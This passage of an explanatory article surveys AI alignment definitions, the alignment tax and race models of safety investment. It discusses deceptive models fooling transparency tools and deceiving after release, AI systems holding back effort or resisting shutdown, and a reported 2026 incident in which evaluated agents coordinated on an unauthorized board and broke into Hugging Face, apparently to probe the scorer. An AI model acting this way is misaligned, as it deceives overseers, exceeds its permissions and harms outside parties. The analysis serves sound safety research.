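### Reducing the tax

Technical researchers can try to lower *T* in two ways. They can advance algorithms that are already alignable, meaning that they know an aligned version or can find one with acceptable effort. Or they can make the algorithms that developers already use alignable.

In the bicycle example, the alignable algorithm might be a program that compares offers by rules the managers can read and correct. It is easy to check but finds worse deals than a neural network, so researchers would try to make it find better ones. Alternatively, they could start with the neural network and look for a way to train it to have the right aim.

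An improvement to an alignable algorithm lowers the tax only if its unaligned competitors improve more slowly. This is why *Alignment tax* describes the approach as "differentially advancing" such algorithms. Suppose the readable program costs three times as much as the neural network for equally good deals, and the rest of the AI industry halves the network's cost every year. The readable program's developers would have to halve its cost every year too, just to keep it at three times the network's, and that would be hard for a small group of researchers.

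Christiano worked on making existing algorithms alignable, which continued his 2017 search for an "aligned analog" of whatever kind of AI works. Ideally, one transformation would work for a class of algorithms, such as deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning with large neural networks), and any improvement in the ordinary version would automatically carry over to the aligned one. If the transformation adds 10 percent to the cost, it will still add 10 percent when the network is a hundred times cheaper, provided the extra steps get cheaper at the same rate. The risk is that no cheap transformation exists for the kind of AI the industry uses. Researchers who start from an alignable algorithm avoid that risk but may build an aligned system that nobody wants to use.

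Suppose either kind of research cuts the price of the aligned assistant to $1.2 million. The tax is then $200,000, and the company will pay it because persuasion and the industry agreement have raised *W* to $250,000. Without them, *W* would be $100,000, and the company would buy the cheaper assistant despite the research.

### Learning, planning and deduction

The algorithms researchers have to align depend on how people build AI. Christiano listed planning, deduction and learning algorithms. A planning algorithm predicts the results of different actions and picks the action that scores best. A deductive algorithm works out what follows from given statements, and a learning algorithm improves from data or feedback. A single system can combine them. For example, a chess program can learn to judge positions and then plan by searching through possible moves.

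A planner is misaligned if it scores actions by a standard that differs from what people want, such as by looking only for the lowest price when the company also cares whether the wheels break. Christiano thought the failures of deduction might be subtler, and asked whether some version of deduction avoids them. Deduction can be misaligned even though valid reasoning from true statements never leads to a false one, because somebody has to choose the starting statements and express the goal in the system's formal language. If they translate "buy good wheels" badly, valid reasoning can still lead to a purchase nobody wanted.

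Christiano was mostly thinking about learning, and he eventually ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, according to the introduction to his 2021 interview on Filan's podcast, AXRP. Shah observed that the tree assumes little about how AI works until this level. The bicycle company would have to decide whether to pay the tax whichever kind of assistant it bought.

Shah wasn't sure that the upper levels make as much sense for every kind of AI. He gave powerful deductive algorithms as a possible exception, but said it would depend on how they became so powerful. One reason for doubt is that a program that proves theorems isn't obviously trying to do anything for its operator, so its aim is harder to separate from its ability. Shah wanted more research that starts from a concrete model of powerful AI and works out the risks within it. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper about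 trained systems that pursue goals of their own, had done this.

### Outer and inner alignment

Outer alignment means finding a training objective that incentivizes aligned behavior. Inner alignment means making sure the trained system robustly pursues that objective, including in situations that did not come up in training.

If the assistant's developers reward it for the savings it reports, it may learn to exaggerate what the parts would otherwise have cost. This is a failure of outer alignment, because the developers rewarded the wrong thing.

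Now suppose they reward actual savings, which is exactly what the company wants. During training, the best deals all happen to be long contracts, and the assistant learns to aim for long contracts instead of savings. After the company starts using it, prices fall. The assistant still signs a ten-year contract, although it can predict that the company will lose money. This is a failure of inner alignment. If it had signed because it wrongly expected prices to rise, that would have been a failure of competence.

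Christiano named three techniques that might help with inner alignment. In adversarial training, developers search for situations in which the system behaves badly and train it on them. Transparency tools let people inspect what happens inside the network. Verification means proving mathematically that the system has some property. Researchers had mostly studied these techniques as ways to make systems more reliable, which would count as work on competence. Shah noted that they may still be needed to make a system's alignment reliable, even if its other abilities don't have to be reliable. The techniques also take labor and computing power, so they are part of the tax.

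People already disagreed about whether transparency tools can catch deception. Shah's November 2019 newsletter describes an argument by Matthew Barnett that a deceptive system could adapt to fool the tools, so developers would need a trained deception checker about as smart as the system. Evan Hubinger, who worked on inner alignment, replied that the tools only have to keep a system from becoming deceptive, not detect every deception. Shah agreed that prevention could be much easier if deception develops slowly. But Hubinger also described a case that checks during training could miss, in which a system hasn't yet realized that deceiving people would help it achieve its goal. Such a system can pass every test honestly and start deceiving people after its release.

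### Going beyond the teacher

Outer alignment is easier when a person understands the task well enough to teach it. An experienced buyer could teach the assistant by letting it imitate her purchases or by rating the purchases it makes. The assistant could also infer her goal from her choices and pursue it. Rating and inference tend to need less data from the teacher than imitation does, which matters when her time is expensive.

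Christiano worked on the harder case, in which the system has to do better than any teacher. Suppose the assistant negotiates thousands of contracts at once, using a model of the market that no human buyer understands. Nobody can show it what to do or reliably judge what it did. It might extrapolate correctly from the simpler purchases it learned on, but machine learning has a poor record in situations very different from its training. It might instead infer what people value and pursue that even in deals they can't understand. To do so, it would need to know which human choices are mistakes. If the buyer often overpays when she is tired, the assistant should treat that as a mistake rather than a preference.

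Christiano preferred to build a better teacher through amplification, a method that resembles the repeated training in his 2017 slides. A buyer who can't judge an enormous contract may be able to split the problem into smaller questions, such as whether the price is fair and whether the supplier can deliver. AI assistants answer these questions, and she combines their answers into a judgment. Developers then train a new assistant to make such judgments itself, and copies of it help her with harder contracts.

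Ethan Perez and colleagues tested one part of this. The Alignment Newsletter covered their work in the same issue as the talk. They trained a system to break hard questions into simpler ones that existing question-answering programs could handle, and it did much better than the baseline on HotpotQA, a standard test of multi-step questions. Shah thought this showed that even a very basic way of splitting questions can work quite well, at least for the AI of the time.

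That is encouraging, but amplification might need many rounds of splitting to judge the enormous contract, and a small mistake in each round could add up to a bad judgment. The method was unlikely to split a question into more than two parts, and it was still unclear whether splitting those parts again would help. The experiment also measured only whether the answers were correct, so it is evidence that splitting questions can make a teacher more competent. It doesn't show that an assistant trained by such a teacher would be trying to do what the company wants.

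## Disputes over where the lines fall, 2018 to 2026

People were arguing about the line between alignment and competence before Christiano drew his tree. In a 2018 discussion of his definition, Wei Dai, an independent researcher who writes about AI and philosophy, agreed with most of Shah's case for separating motivation from competence. But he thought the separation put some crucial and urgent problems on the competence side, where they would look unimportant, such as helping people understand their own values better and defending those values against manipulation by other AIs.

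### Harm from well-meaning systems

Dai thought an AI with good motives could still damage human values. Machine-learning systems often fail in situations unlike their training, and he saw no reason to expect people's values to hold up better. An AI might give people so much power so quickly that their moral development couldn't keep up. It might offer them something like a more powerful version of video games or social media, which part of them can't resist. Or, while sincerely trying to help, it might make moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive.

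The loyal assistant from the fruit example could make this last mistake. Suppose H asks whether she should give up her job to look after her father. The assistant gives the most convincing argument it can find for resigning, neither of them notices the flaw in it, and H resigns. The assistant was trying to help, so it is aligned in Christiano's sense, and its mistake was one of competence. The mistake is just as serious, and millions of people may be using the same assistant.

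Dai agreed with Shah that a well-motivated AI would easily realize that it should help people understand their values, but he thought actually helping them was much harder. He also doubted that the AI could simply avoid irreversible actions in the meantime, because what counts as irreversible depends on one's values. For example, someone who cares only about preventing suffering might think all her money should go toward stopping space colonization, and so see any other spending as an irreversible loss. If an AI has very little idea what people value, almost any action is irreversible on some view it can't rule out.

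Shah replied that he meant something more ordinary. The AI should get approval before doing things that a human would find crazy, just as most employees have a sense of which decisions need their manager's approval. People could gradually let it do more, and be very cautious about approving anything with a large impact. But Dai didn't trust the people giving the approval. He compared a human to a badly designed AI that is full of security holes and has passed safety tests on only a very narrow range of inputs. A much more powerful AI could corrupt such a person just by asking about the wrong plan. To be safe, the AI would need the competence to break its plans into questions the person can handle.

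Dai has the stronger argument. The comparison with employees depends on managers mostly hearing familiar kinds of proposals from people about as clever as they are. An AI that proposes things nobody has thought of before needs a lot of skill just to ask permission properly, so a well-meaning system can't count on good motives to make up for weak abilities.

Dai and Shah were closer on manipulation. Dai noted that it could come from an AI aligned with somebody else. If Alice wants to manipulate Bob and her AI does what she wants, better alignment won't protect him. Shah accepted this but wanted to deal with it mostly through people and institutions. In the three-way division, this kind of manipulation belongs under coping with impacts, while the bad advice about H's job belongs under competence.

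Dai then asked why the same hope about institutions didn't also make alignment less urgent, since people could coordinate to delay AI until they had solved alignment. Shah answered that delaying AI would interfere with something already under way, whereas norms for using advanced AI were not yet settled. He also argued that people accept limits on their future selves more easily than on their present ones. He added that he had started with an intuition and then looked for reasons behind it.

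Christiano said he considered alignment more urgent for purely quantitative reasons. He thought there was more than a one in three chance that AI would be solidly superhuman within 20 years of "subjective" time (roughly, time measured by how much thinking gets done). He guessed that misalignment would then destroy about 20 percent of the future's value. A one in three chance of losing 20 percent is an expected loss of just under 7 percent, or about 0.3 percent for each of the 20 years. He guessed that work on how society's values change would be about a tenth as cost-effective as work on alignment.

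Dai thought the two risks were about equally large, each above 20 percent if superhuman AI arrived on that schedule. He also said that perhaps 20 people worked full time on AI motivation and, as far as he knew, nobody worked on the corruption of values. Even if the second risk was ten times smaller, a simple rule of thumb would give it two researchers. Christiano was happy with about ten people on motivation for each one on values. Although they disagreed a lot about the size of the risk, they hardly disagreed that the next step was to find two people to work on the corruption of values.

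Christiano was less worried, partly because he thought alignment itself would help. People could think about their values somewhere sheltered, at their own pace, while aligned AIs competed on their behalf and protected their resources. He thought the bigger obstacle was that most people don't care how their values drift, which more research wouldn't change. Dai drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that if users don't care, AI designers have more influence over how those values develop, and a few designers are easier to persuade than all of their users.

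After this exchange, Christiano still thought that motivation contained the most urgent part of the problem, but he agreed to be more careful about saying so. He and Dai would both have been content to call the broad problem "beneficial AI" and reserve "alignment" for the narrow one if everyone else had switched too.

### What "what H wants" means

Some of their disagreement came from the word "wants". Dai read it in the everyday sense, as whatever H currently thinks she wants. If H is wrong about her own values and asks for something that would harm them, then on Dai's reading an AI that obeys her is aligned by Christiano's definition, but it doesn't fit MIRI's description of a system that reliably pursues beneficial goals.

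Christiano had meant something else. He distinguished three things an AI could care about:

- what is good, if there are moral facts that don't depend on anybody's opinion
- what the user "actually wants" in some idealized sense
- what the user currently wants in a narrow sense

He meant the idealized sense and thought the first two were pretty similar in practice. He also defended this as normal English. If a friend tries to help you get what you want but fails to mention something that would completely change your mind, you would say the friend made a mistake.

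On this reading, an AI that obeys H's harmful request without comment is either mistaken about what she wants or isn't trying to give it to her. Dai accepted that this explained a large part of the confusion. But he expected the confusion to continue, because most people take "wants" and "values" in their everyday sense, so he suggested adding an adjective.

The idealized reading makes the definition more attractive but harder to apply. You can ask H whether she wants oranges, but not what she would want after hearing every relevant consideration. Two observers who disagree about that will also disagree about whether an assistant is trying to provide it. The reading also doesn't remove Dai's first worry, because an assistant can sincerely aim at what H would want on reflection and still talk her into resigning with a bad argument.

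### Whether "trying" can carry the weight

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment theory, objected to the other half of the definition. She thought intent alignment was too ill-defined and, where its meaning was clear, too weak to deal with the urgent core of the problem.

Kosoy's example was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system watches what somebody does and infers the goal behind it. The system needs assumptions about how behavior relates to goals, and if these are wrong it may infer an entirely wrong goal. Suppose the bicycle company's assistant learns from a buyer who overpays on Friday evenings because she is tired. If it assumes that she never makes mistakes, it concludes that the company likes to pay more on Friday evenings. One could describe this assistant as trying to do what the company wants but having a false belief about it, or as trying to do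 something the company doesn't want. Kosoy asked where being wrong about the user's wishes ends and pursuing something unrelated begins. She suspected that the answer depends on both the algorithm and how people choose to interpret it.

One way to draw the line is to correct the assistant and see how it responds. If the buyer tells it that she was just tired, an assistant that is trying to learn the company's goal should revise its estimate of that goal, while one that has adopted higher Friday prices as its own goal will carry on. This test fits the assistance games that Shah saw as a partial formal version of intent alignment. But it can fail in the cases Kosoy cared about, because an assistant with bad enough assumptions about people will misread the correction too.

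Hubinger gave a more technical definition, calling an agent intent-aligned if its "behavioral objective", meaning whatever it appears to be optimizing for, is aligned with humans. Formally, this objective is the goal that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from the agent's behavior. Behavior in training may not be enough to identify that goal. For example, developers might reward a program for reaching the end of a maze, with a red arrow marking the end in every training maze. The program may have learned to reach the end or to reach the arrow. Its behavior in training is the same either way, so an observer can tell which it learned only by putting the arrow somewhere else. The definition therefore gives "trying" a clearer meaning, but applying it may require knowing what a system would do in untested situations.

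Shah accepted that the division between motivation and competence doesn't make sense for an incoherent system with no single aim, such as a group of agents working at cross-purposes. He thought one could still say that such a system is not intent-aligned, even if nobody could say what it is trying to do.

Kosoy's claim that the definition is too weak rested on a stranger case, in which an AI concludes, through faulty reasoning, that it is living in a simulation run by another powerful AI. If that were true, its user would approve of some irreversible action, so the AI takes the action and causes a catastrophe despite meaning well. Such a mistake would be serious because the AI could carry it out through a sophisticated plan.

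Shah agreed that this was possible in theory but said it would surprise him, especially if developers trained their systems to accept correction. He argued that if the AI could predict that the real user would say no, it would be hard to call it intent-aligned. Kosoy answered that the AI might be unable to predict this because of its false belief. She added that if safety also depends on accepting correction, Shah had conceded that intent alignment isn't enough.

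Christiano never claimed that intent alignment was enough. Shah and Kosoy disagreed mainly about how likely an AI with the right intent is to cause harm anyway. Shah saw no argument that this was more likely than an AI having the wrong goal, and Kosoy replied that an unlikely risk can still be urgent if it is large and takes a long time to solve. Shah imagined her claiming that intent alignment would cut the risk from 10 percent to 3, while her own research would cut it to 1. On those invented figures, intent alignment is a good place to start because it removes seven of the nine percentage points that her research would, but it leaves three times as much risk.

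### Krueger's definitions and outcome alignment

David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, noticed the confusion over terms when he and a friend discovered that they had been using "value aligned" differently without realizing it. He separated several meanings and added one of his own:

| Kind of alignment | Condition on the AI | A purchasing assistant that meets it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Holistic | Has the same ultimate values as its operator | Cares about everything the owner cares about, and just as much |
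| Parochial | Wants to do a particular task as its operator would prefer, within the limits of that task | Wants good wheels at good prices, and has no values beyond purchasing |
| Sufficient | Could pursue its ultimate values without creating a serious risk of existential catastrophe | May be useless at buying wheels, but wants humans to keep control of the future |
| Intent (Christiano's) | Is trying to do what its operator wants | Tries to buy what the company wants, and may get it wrong |
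| "Benigned" | Is not actively trying to do anything its operator doesn't want | May ignore the company, but doesn't work against it |

Having the same values here means wanting the same state of the world. If the owner wants a lakeside house, a holistically aligned assistant wants the owner to have one and doesn't want one for itself.

Krueger and his friend agreed that a superintelligent AI with only parochial alignment would not be safe by default. It would lack the background values that stop a human buyer from, for example, ruining a supplier's town to get cheaper wheels. Developers might still make it safe by confining it to its task. A system with sufficient alignment would pose no threat to humanity, but it might be no good at anything people want from it.

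Krueger found Christiano's definition intuitive but wasn't satisfied with it, because nobody has a good way to determine the intentions of a system they can't see into. A commenter asked whether ultimate values weren't just as hard to determine. Krueger answered that people know an AI's values if they program it with a particular reward function. The commenter wondered whether that would be true of a system rewarded for genetic fitness. This is Christiano's point about evolution, and it counts against Krueger's answer.

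Christiano and Krueger also sorted failures differently. If developers reward an assistant for real savings but it learns to aim for long contracts, Christiano's tree counts this as a failure of inner alignment. Krueger thought that when a system optimizes the right reward function badly, this can be viewed as a capabilities problem, which still matters but falls outside alignment. A company using Krueger's sorting could therefore report perfect alignment even if its assistant knowingly signed ten-year contracts that would lose money.

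Other people define alignment by results, which is sometimes called outcome alignment. In this sense, a system is aligned if it actually does what its operator wants. The assistant who mistakenly buys apples instead of oranges fails, while a corrupt assistant who buys oranges for the commission passes. Outcome alignment is much easier to check, at least when people can judge the result. But a record of good results doesn't show whether the assistant will keep buying oranges once another grocer pays a larger commission on apples. This definition also puts motivation and competence back into one problem, because a system needs both to get good results reliably.

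### Many people and many systems

All of these definitions compare one AI with one operator. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, treated this as a special case of delegation, in which humans hand responsibility for a task to AI systems. They classified delegation by whether there are one or several humans, and one or several systems. The bicycle trade could contain all four kinds:

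- One company uses one purchasing assistant (single/single).
- The company adds assistants for sales and for pricing, and all three have to work together (single/multi).
- Several companies share an assistant and disagree about what it should do (multi/single).
- Every company has its own assistants, and they all bid for the same aluminum (multi/multi).

Critch and Krueger examined 29 research directions for their effect on human survival. Of these, 12 concern one human and one system, as alignment in Christiano's sense does, and the other 17 involve several of one or both. They also listed dangers that can arise from social conditions, such as unsafe races to develop AI, the economic displacement of humans, and people becoming enfeebled.

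Jack Koch, a researcher who was building his own map of the field, used this idea to redraw Christiano's tree. He put delegation above alignment, so that alignment became the single/single branch of delegation. One reason was that it isn't clear what it would mean for a group of AIs to be "aligned" with a group of people who want different things, but people already have some idea of what it means for one group to delegate successfully to another, because organizations do it. He also wanted the tree to show that systems can each be aligned with their own users and still cause a disaster together.

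He also made two smaller changes. He added a branch for research that clarifies confused concepts, including "alignment" itself. He also followed Hubinger in using "objective robustness" for what Christiano had called inner alignment. He reserved "inner alignment" for cases where the trained system is itself an optimizer, searching among possible actions for those that best serve a goal. The maze program that heads for the red arrow fails at objective robustness whether it searches for a route or has merely learned to turn toward red.

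Koch also noted that the tree depends on the goal at the top. If the goal is the best possible future, making AI competent clearly belongs in the tree. But if the goal is to avoid extinction, some work on competence may do more harm than good, because a weak system can't kill everybody, whatever it is trying to do.

Shah commented on Koch's version in December 2020. He agreed that aligning each system with its user doesn't guarantee a good outcome, but pointed out that the original tree already included the other problems under coping with impacts. He also thought that a solution for one person and one system would help with the rest. For example, developers who want an AI to divide something fairly among many people would first need to know how to build one that aims at fairness as humans understand it. There was a further dispute about who is best placed to solve problems with many parties,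 and whether technical researchers should also work on them directly.

Koch's tree and Christiano's contain much the same problems, but the redrawing affects what people are likely to notice. "Coping with impacts" suggests work that comes after the engineering, whereas a company whose three assistants have to cooperate faces an engineering problem from the beginning. That problem is hard to place in Christiano's tree, because each assistant may be aligned and competent, and the trouble may affect only the company.

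### Carlsmith's definition of success

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025), started from what people want to achieve with superintelligent AI, meaning AI that is vastly better than any human expert at almost every mental task. In his account, people solve the alignment problem if they do four things:

- They avoid losing control to AI systems (Safety).
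- They gain access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI (Benefits).
- They build superintelligent AI agents (Creation).
- They become able to draw out those agents' main beneficial abilities safely (Elicitation).

Carlsmith described other ways to avoid failure. People "avoid" the problem if they never build such agents, and none had been built when he wrote. They "handle" it if they build the agents but can safely use them only in limited ways, such as for research in mathematics. In either case, people can still get the main benefits by other means, such as less capable AI. Carlsmith called safety without those benefits a "costly non-failure" and thought people should accept it if necessary.

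Carlsmith left open what motives the agents should have. An earlier version of his notes says that people could solve the problem through control alone, even if their superintelligences did not share human values. A hostile AI in a secure box is not aligned on Christiano's definition, but it could be part of a solution on Carlsmith's if people could get its help safely. A reader objected that success shouldn't depend on intense or exploitative control. Carlsmith admitted that "solved" would be a bit odd if the AIs were like prisoners who would kill their guards at the first good chance. But he expected safety to come from a mixture of what AIs want and what they are able to do, as it usually does with humans.

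Carlsmith dropped the requirement of a good motive but kept a version of the line between trying and succeeding. He defined elicitation by how well an agent would perform if it were "trying its hardest to do the task in the desired way." If the purchasing assistant could save the company $400,000 with its best effort but saves only $300,000 because it is holding back, the company has failed to elicit ability worth $100,000. If $300,000 is the best it can do, elicitation is complete and the company needs a more capable assistant. Christiano asks whether the assistant is trying, while Carlsmith asks whether the company gets the results it would get if the assistant were trying. Carlsmith's question allows for methods that make an unwilling system perform, but somebody still has to estimate what its best effort would look like.

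He also kept the line between alignment and impacts. The benefits only have to be available, so a government that could use its AI to cure cancer but chooses not to has still solved the problem. An AI has "gone rogue" when it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended, for example by resisting shutdown, escaping from its environment or taking resources without permission, so an AI that seizes territory because a dictator intended it to doesn't count.

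Carlsmith also set a less demanding standard for the alignment tax than some people do. He asked only that the tax be low enough to prevent a loss of control given the competition that actually exists, not so low that safe developers could keep up with even extremely incautious ones. He hoped safe superintelligent advisers would help people with hard ethical and philosophical questions, much as Shah had hoped in 2018, and he did not require AIs to fully share the values people would endorse after ideal reflection. Dai was still not reassured, and said in response to the earlier notes that he didn't want humanity to bet the universe on any particular theory of what values are while it understood the subject so poorly.

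### The Hugging Face break-in

An incident in July 2026 shows how hard these lines can be to apply. OpenAI was testing its agents' ability to carry out cyberattacks when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, described the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding how the test's scorer worked, not stealing the answers.

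The agents had the skill to do what they set out to do. But competence also includes knowing what the operator wants, and OpenAI had put them in a test where the task was to attack computers. If they believed that Hugging Face was a permitted target, the failure was one of competence, like that of the assistant who buys apples in good faith. If they knew that OpenAI would object and went ahead anyway, it was a failure of intent, like that of the assistant who takes the grocer's commission.

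The motive that METR reported points toward intent but doesn't settle the matter. An agent trying to learn how the scorer works may care more about its score than about the exercise. But a student who asks how the teacher will mark an essay may want to cheat, or may just want to know what the teacher is looking for. The two explanations differ in whether the agents thought they had permission. Their messages and written reasoning could be good evidence of that, particularly if some of them wrote that the target was off limits and then attacked it. However, the reasons a model writes down are not always the ones that produced its behavior.

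The design of the test also failed, since isolated agents should not have been able to reach each other or an outside company. In Christiano's terms this was a failure of boxing, which he kept separate from alignment. Better isolation would have prevented the break-in, but poor isolation doesn't explain why the agents attacked. If their training had rewarded high scores regardless of how they got them, the attack would trace back to a failure of outer alignment.

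There may also be no single answer. Some of the 700 agents may have misunderstood the rules, others may have ignored them, and some may have followed the rest. About 500 didn't join, perhaps because they saw it was wrong or because they never had the chance. In Critch and Krueger's terms, one developer had delegated to many systems, and describing each agent's aim might not explain what they did together.

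Carlsmith's definition is quicker to apply. The agents gained access that nobody had given them, and it is safe to assume that OpenAI did not intend them to attack Hugging Face, so they had gone rogue whether or not they misunderstood the rules. That is enough to justify stopping them, and OpenAI did later pause some of its training. But knowing that the agents had gone rogue isn't enough to work out what to repair. To find out, OpenAI could repeat the test inside a sealed copy of the network, telling some agents plainly which targets are off limits and giving others no score to chase. If the plain instruction stopped the attacks, misunderstanding would be the better explanation, provided the agents couldn't tell that the test was a repeat.

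## Models of when a lower tax makes the world safer, 2013 to 2024

However people define alignment, an aligned system only helps if developers choose it over a cheaper unaligned one. In the simplest model, they do so when the tax is no larger than their willingness to pay (*T* ≤ *W*). Nobody knows what *W* would be for developers of very powerful AI, so the useful question is how likely they are to accept a tax of a given size.

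All the probabilities in this table are invented. The right-hand column is for the case where a governance campaign, such as a push for an agreement between developers, has made developers more willing to accept the alignment tax.

| Cost of the aligned system | Chance that developers pay | Chance after the campaign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same as unaligned | 1 | 1 |
| 10 percent more | 0.80 | 0.88 |
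| Double | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Tenfold | 0.05 | 0.12 |

If technical work cuts the alignment tax from a tenfold increase in cost to a doubling, the chance that developers pay it rises by 35 percentage points. Cutting the tax further, to a 10 percent increase, adds another 40 points. The campaign alone adds 20 points if alignment doubles the cost, 8 if it adds 10 percent, and nothing if alignment is free, so governance has little left to do about the tax once it is near zero. The campaign also does little if alignment raises the cost tenfold, because developers would probably still refuse to pay.

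Technical work and governance can strengthen or replace each other. After the campaign, cutting the cost from tenfold to double raises the chance of payment by 48 percentage points instead of 35, because developers are more willing to pay double. Cutting it from double to 10 percent then adds only 28 points instead of 40, because they might well have paid double anyway. The campaign is also a hedge against uncertainty about the size of the tax. If the last three costs in the table are equally likely, it raises the overall chance of payment from about 42 to 53 percent.

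Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes the same two levers as better safety technology and a larger safety budget, and explains when this model works and when it doesn't. It works for a developer who worries about catastrophe but is in a hurry. It also works when concerned employees can bargain for safety measures up to some total cost, because they will ask for the ones that reduce risk most for the money. It works badly when the pressure for safety comes from people with other priorities or little information. Suppose two measures cost $1 million each. One cuts the risk of disaster by five percentage points but is invisible outside the company, and the other cuts it by one point but looks impressive. A company that mainly wants to reassure the public will choose the second, and making the first cheaper may not change that.

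### Racing to build the first AI

In the threshold model, each developer's willingness is also fixed, though in reality it may depend heavily on what rivals do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a race between *n* teams. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the first AI. Only that AI can cause a disaster, which it does with probability 1 − *s*, and otherwise it works.

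A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind whose AI works, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own, so they all choose the same safety level *s*. A team that lowers *s* by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, so the expected loss is *ε*/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If that value exceeds 1, the teams choose full safety. With two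 bitter rivals (*e* = 1) and *μ* = 1, each chooses a safety level of one half, so the risk of disaster is 50 percent. With five such teams, it is 80 percent.

If every team knows all the capabilities, the most capable team wins, but the size of its lead, Δ, limits how much safety it can choose. If the leader chooses a safety level of *s*, the runner-up can win only by choosing a level below *s* − Δ. This is worth doing only if *s* − Δ is more than (1 − *e*)*s*, the payoff the runner-up expects from letting the leader win. The leader can therefore raise its safety to Δ/*e* before the runner-up has a reason to compete. A leader that is 0.3 ahead of a bitter rival (*e* = 1) chooses a safety level of 0.3 and causes a disaster 70 percent of the time.

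In the remaining case, each team knows only its own capability *x*, and chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Less capable teams take more risk. The formulas for all three cases give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity *e* | *μ* | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
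| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Less enmity always reduces the risk. Having fewer teams usually reduces it too, but increases it when each team knows only its own capability and *μ* is large. With *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to about 1.3 percent, because a reckless team can win only if every team happens to be weak.

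Surprisingly, the teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the position of AI researchers in 2013, who knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. When each team knows its own capability, also knowing its rivals' can raise the risk further or lower it, depending on *e* and *μ*.

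The model has no separate term for the alignment tax, because each unit of safety always lowers a team's score by one unit, but one is easy to add. If each unit of safety instead lowers the score by *t* units, a team's score is *c* − *ts*, which ranks the teams in the same order as *c*/*t* − *s*. Halving the tax therefore has the same effect as doubling *μ*. A larger *μ* never increases the risk, so neither does a lower tax. For two bitter rivals who know each other's capabilities, halving the tax can cut the risk from 67 to 42 percent, as in the first two rows of the table. The teams give up as much score as before but get twice as much safety, until they reach full safety.

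Armstrong and colleagues doubted that anybody could do much about *μ*, which depends mostly on the technology. Their best suggestion was to favor lines of research in which taking risks brings little advantage, an approach similar to Christiano's later idea of advancing alignable algorithms. They were more hopeful about reducing enmity, for example by building trust between groups, sharing discoveries or merging projects.

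### When the leader might lose

In the 2013 model the highest score wins for certain, and real research involves more luck than that. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of the rules but made the outcome uncertain. Two states race to build a powerful military technology, and a state's performance *k* is again its capability minus its safety. State 1 wins with probability

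exp(*mk*₁) / (exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)),

where *m* is how decisive the race is. Suppose one state is ahead by 0.5. If *m* = 1 it wins about 62 percent of the time, and if *m* = 10 it wins more than 99 percent of the time. A high *m* suits a technology that improves on an existing one, since everybody knows roughly what the work involves. A low *m* suits one that needs a search through many ideas.

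More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety gives a much better chance of winning. Decisiveness also changes the effect of information. States that learn of each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close together and cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that open knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge except when the race is highly decisive. This matters for the alignment tax, because developers can hardly agree to slow down together without learning something about how far along the others are. The finding suggests that the inspections needed for such an agreement would add danger only in highly decisive races, whereas the 2013 model alone suggests they would usually make bitter rivals more reckless.

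Later models have added timing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026) in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. The firms race forever when the risk is low and stop racing when it is high, and they find it harder to keep a safe pace when capabilities are hidden. The paper also cites Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) as showing that splitting a fixed pool of industry resources among more developers shifts those resources toward speed.

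Competition can also increase investment in safety when it is among a developer's customers, rather than among rival developers as in race models. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) analyzes a market in which one company provides an AI model to firms that bear costs when it is unsafe. These firms will pay more for access to a safer model, and competition among them generally leads the provider to invest more in safety. This result applies to harms that customers notice and pay for, such as an assistant promising refunds the shop never offered. It applies much less to a disaster that would hit everybody, because no customer bears enough of that cost to pay for preventing it.

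### Cheaper computing power

In the race models so far, each developer starts with a fixed capability. But developers buy much of their capability, particularly computing power, so its price can affect how much safety they choose. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modeled this explicitly as a safety tax and cited Christiano's talk for the idea. Each developer buys computing power, uses an amount *X*ₚ of it for performance and *X*ₛ for safety, and gets

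*p* = *B* × *X*ₚ^*β*

*s* = *A* × *X*ₛ^*α* × *p*^(−*θ*)

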